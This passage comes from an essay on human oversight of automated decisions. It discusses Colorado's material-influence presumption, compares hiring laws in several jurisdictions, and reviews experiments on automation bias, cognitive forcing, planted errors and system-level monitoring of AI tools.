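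Dana has no way to answer this question about cause and effect, so the rules start from a presumption. The adopted text, as quoted in the recruiters' newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), treats a score or ranking as a material influence if the employer reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently reviewed substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had the authority and expertise to judge. A decision that went against the output also counts as evidence.

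The rules include a case much like Dana's, in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews the candidates and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager had picked whoever the software ranked first and read nothing about the candidates, the employer would have no such evidence.

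Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the earlier October draft confused correlation with causation. That draft applied the presumption when the decision-maker had seen the output and the outcome was consistent with it. A skilled reviewer who independently reached the right answer would therefore fall under the presumption whenever the software was also right.

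Crenshaw is correct that agreement does not prove influence. But somebody has to bear the burden of proof, and an employer can keep records of its reviews, whereas a rejected applicant cannot find out what the recruiter was thinking. A wrong presumption also does fairly little harm. It legally obliges the employer to inform applicants and offer a review, but it does not make using the score unlawful or establish that anyone discriminated.

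A rejected applicant must get a notice within 30 days explaining the software's part in the decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also required the notice to describe the role of any human reviewers. In one of its examples, an employer gives an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. Such a notice would make it harder for a company to let applicants believe that a person had read their applications carefully when no one had.

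If an applicant asks for a human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to complete the review, and AI "may not assist". MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes the August version of this right. That version applied where a review was commercially reasonable, and the reviewer had to be independent where feasible. It presumed that a review was required for severe and irreversible denials of basic needs. Barring AI help removes one source of deference, but a reviewer who knows the first decision may still be anchored to it.

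The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. California's rules start the same day with a much narrower test. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that they cover software only if it "substantially replaces" human decision-making. The rules don't apply to a business if a person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

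| Law | What brings it into play | The recruiter reads the file and the score | The recruiter rejects on the score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision | Usually not covered, unless she draws strongly on a vendor's score | Covered, and the employer needs an exception |
| UK 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement | Not covered | Usually allowed, with a right to human review |
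| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk tool | Covered from December 2027 | Covered from December 2027 |
| Colorado | Material influence | Presumed, but the employer can probably rebut it | Presumed, and very hard to rebut |
| California | Software substantially replaces the human decision | Not covered | Covered |

### Evidence of review and evidence of independence

Colorado's list of evidence comes close to defining meaningful human involvement as review by someone with enough information, competence, time and power to change the outcome. An employer whose reviewers have all four has removed most of the obvious reasons for rubber-stamping, but it has not shown that the software made no difference to the outcome.

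The analysts at Greenfields, the fictional farming cooperative, had the data, relevant expertise, about an hour, and full authority to reject the agent's suggestions. A company employing them could produce evidence for every point on Colorado's list. Yet the agent's randomly assigned preferences shifted their choices by 72 percentage points.

One of the two standards that the Colorado Department of Law suggested in August would have dealt with this more directly. Its list of possible evidence included the decision-maker having "recorded an independent judgment" before the output became available. A dated note reading "reject, no relevant experience", written before the score appeared, is much better evidence that the score did not cause the rejection than a log of someone opening the file. According to Crenshaw, the department chose the other standard, which allows an output to be a minor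 factor if other information played a significantly larger role.

An employer could also measure the effect. Suppose 1,000 applicants score below 60, and the software hides the scores of 200 of them, chosen at random, until the recruiter has decided whom to interview. If she interviews 15 percent of the applicants whose scores are hidden and 5 percent of the others, her seeing a low score reduces an applicant's chance of an interview by 10 percentage points. Nobody gets a false score, and the recruiter still reads applications as usual. The test would show whether the reviews in her office are as independent as the employer believes, though not why she rejected Dana.

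### Two objections to oversight rules

Ben Green's survey of 41 policies found three approaches to human oversight. Some policies restrict solely automated decisions, some require that a person keep discretion to override the algorithm, and some add that the person's input must be "meaningful". Green's objection to all three is that people oversee algorithms badly and the rules make faulty tools look safe. An agency that could not defend using a risk score alone might get approval by promising that a caseworker will check the score.

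Before using an algorithm for a decision, an agency would have to justify using one at all under Green's proposal, and show evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review that justification and could reject it. This process seems right for a new child-protection score, where an agency has time to run a trial. It is harder to apply to general-purpose software, which staff can start using for a new task at any time. A pre-launch trial also cannot anticipate every later change in the software or the workload.

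*Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, describes a related mistake called the "MABA-MABA trap", which is to assume that combining people's judgement with machines' calculation gives the strengths of both. The name comes from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Neither list includes the weaknesses that the combination itself creates, such as poor handovers and inattention.

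Some legal scholars argue that lawmakers should decide what the human reviewer's role is. It might be to correct errors, keep things running in an emergency, give reasons, treat people with dignity, slow the process down or take responsibility. These jobs need different people and working conditions. A recruiter who explains a rejection to an applicant needs to understand the decision and have time to talk, while one who catches the software's mistakes needs to see the evidence without being swayed by the score. If the law requires only "human oversight", an employer can hire someone to explain decisions and claim that this person also checks them for errors.

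The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination, one of the jobs legislators most often give them. In an experiment published in 2025, about 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated and others used a fair one. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory recommendations as the fair ones, and their own biases also affected the decisions. In follow-up discussions, professionals described putting their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the system.

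These people were not necessarily careless. Suppose software recommends 60 percent of male applicants and 50 percent of equally qualified women. A recruiter who sees ten of each would expect six recommendations for men and five for women, a difference that is easy to miss. An employer with 1,000 of each would expect 600 and 500, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times if the software treated men and women alike. Asking individual reviewers to spot this kind of discrimination is therefore unlikely to work, because each of them sees too few applicants.

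### Physicians and a failing heart monitor

Article 14 will require that overseers be able to notice when a system malfunctions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians can do this. They recruited 48 people in Germany: 18 final-year medical students, 19 resident physicians and 11 experienced doctors. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of the sound, and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system.

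The researchers told the participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the next ten, 50 percent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last block they also paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as a further clue that something had broken.

Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the recording first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Making people answer first is a form of "cognitive forcing", a design that interrupts quick acceptance of advice and makes people think about the evidence.

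Participants' average accuracy with the AI fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Since the question had only two answers and the AI was always wrong by then, they were still following it in about 42 percent of cases. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 18 said they had noticed.

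In the last block, participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the answer first. The groups had only 24 people each, so this difference could easily fail to replicate, but the result does not support the idea that an independent first answer protects people.

The mismatched displays in the last block complicate the comparison because they made the task stranger. However, the participants who decided first gave their initial answers with the same mismatched displays, and those answers did not become significantly less accurate over the experiment. The AI's advice evidently led them to abandon correct answers.

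Schlicker and colleagues suggest a reason. As the AI got worse and contradicted the participants more often, their confidence in their own first answers dropped sooner than their trust in the AI. They may have taken the disagreements as evidence against themselves. Schlicker and colleagues present this as tentative, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. Suppose a doctor is right 70 percent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If the AI's accuracy is a, the chance that it is the AI is

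0.3a / (0.3a + 0.7(1 − a)).

When an AI that is 96 percent accurate disagrees with the doctor, it is right 91 percent of the time, so a doctor who believes the advertised accuracy should usually accept the AI's answer. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50 percent, it is right in only 30 percent of disagreements, and she should usually keep her own answer. Deciding before she sees the AI's answer gives her an independent opinion, but it does not tell her how accurate the AI is.

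Once the AI's accuracy dropped, the physicians did better with it than it did alone, so they caught some of its mistakes. But they did worse than they had without it. In the first block, when the AI was right nine times in ten, they did worse with it than it did alone. Real malfunctions may be subtler than a fall to zero accuracy within 40 recordings, and a doctor seeing a patient would have more information than one recording. Schlicker and colleagues found no effect of experience, but 11 experienced doctors are too few to rule one out.

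### Forcing, explaining and withholding

Cognitive forcing did better in an earlier experiment. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked about 200 people online how to cut the carbohydrates in various meals, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Participants accepted fewer bad recommendations with all three designs than with designs that showed a recommendation and an explanation at once, but they still accepted some. They liked the most effective designs least, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others.

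Other results suggest that deciding first makes people more stubborn, which helps only if they are right. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI support. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not its advice was accurate. Estimating first did help Green and Chen's participants, but the model they were learning from had not been sabotaged. Deciding first is probably more useful when a machine's reliability is stable and known than when the machine has broken.

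Explanations have a mixed record too. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians on written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered this by about 11 points. When the AI also showed which parts of the chest X-ray it had relied on, accuracy was still about 9 points lower than without AI, even though those parts often had nothing to do with the illness and should have exposed the bias.

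In a 2023 study using mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on a wrong AI when an explanation made its answer much easier to check than working out the maze themselves. People can see at once whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, but a clinician looking at a heat map on an X-ray still has to know what the illness looks like to tell whether the diagnosis is wrong.

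A designer can also withhold the machine's answer and show it only where it is likely to help. A large German study of breast screening, published by Nora Eisemann and colleagues in 2025, used software that labelled some scans as normal and made no suggestion on others. When the software rated a scan highly suspicious, it alerted the radiologist only after she had judged the scan to be clear, and prompted her to look again.

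The software raised about 4,000 such alerts among the roughly 260,000 women screened with it. Radiologists accepted around a quarter of them, which led to the diagnosis of about 200 cancers they had initially missed. They found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, without calling back more women for further tests. Radiologists chose when to use the software, so the comparison was not randomised, although the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups. The study is still good evidence that a second look can change outcomes, though in this design the software was checking the radiologists.

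### Planted errors

People also miss mistakes because mistakes are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task like screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. A recruiter or doctor checking good software is also looking for something rare.

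Airports deal with this by using software that inserts the image of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it. The planted images give her something to find and let her employer measure how often she finds them. An office could do the same with a decision aid by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and intercepting them before they take effect.

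An experiment by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, published in 2008, gives this idea some support. People who had experienced a diagnostic aid's failures during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail. Some of them still followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

Planted errors also let an office measure review when it rarely learns the truth about its cases. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors in a month, her catch rate is about 60 percent, although with so few errors the true rate could plausibly range from 36 to 81 percent. The office should also count how many sound recommendations she rejects, since someone who rejected everything would catch all 20. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, because a reviewer may easily spot an application for the wrong job yet miss a score that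 undervalues people who took time off to raise children.

### Watching the system as a whole

Schlicker and colleagues think hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting malfunctions, because they can monitor the system across many patients. Their experiment can illustrate how this might work. Suppose 24 doctors, each right 70 percent of the time, assess ten recordings each and write down their answers before seeing the AI's. They would disagree with a 96 percent accurate AI about 76 times out of 240, and about 120 times if its accuracy fell to 50 percent. At 96 percent accuracy, chance would rarely take the count above 90, so the hospital could detect the problem even if no doctor noticed it.

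Deciding first would then be worth the extra time, even though it did not improve individual decisions in the trial, because it records what people think before the machine influences them. Without that record, a hospital would see only the final answers, in which many disagreements have already disappeared.

Monitoring of this kind still needs someone with the power to switch the system off. It also misses errors that people and software share, since these produce no disagreement. If an employer's recruiters and software both undervalued applicants from the same neighbourhood, the employer would have to compare outcomes between groups, or interview some of the applicants both had rejected, to find the error.
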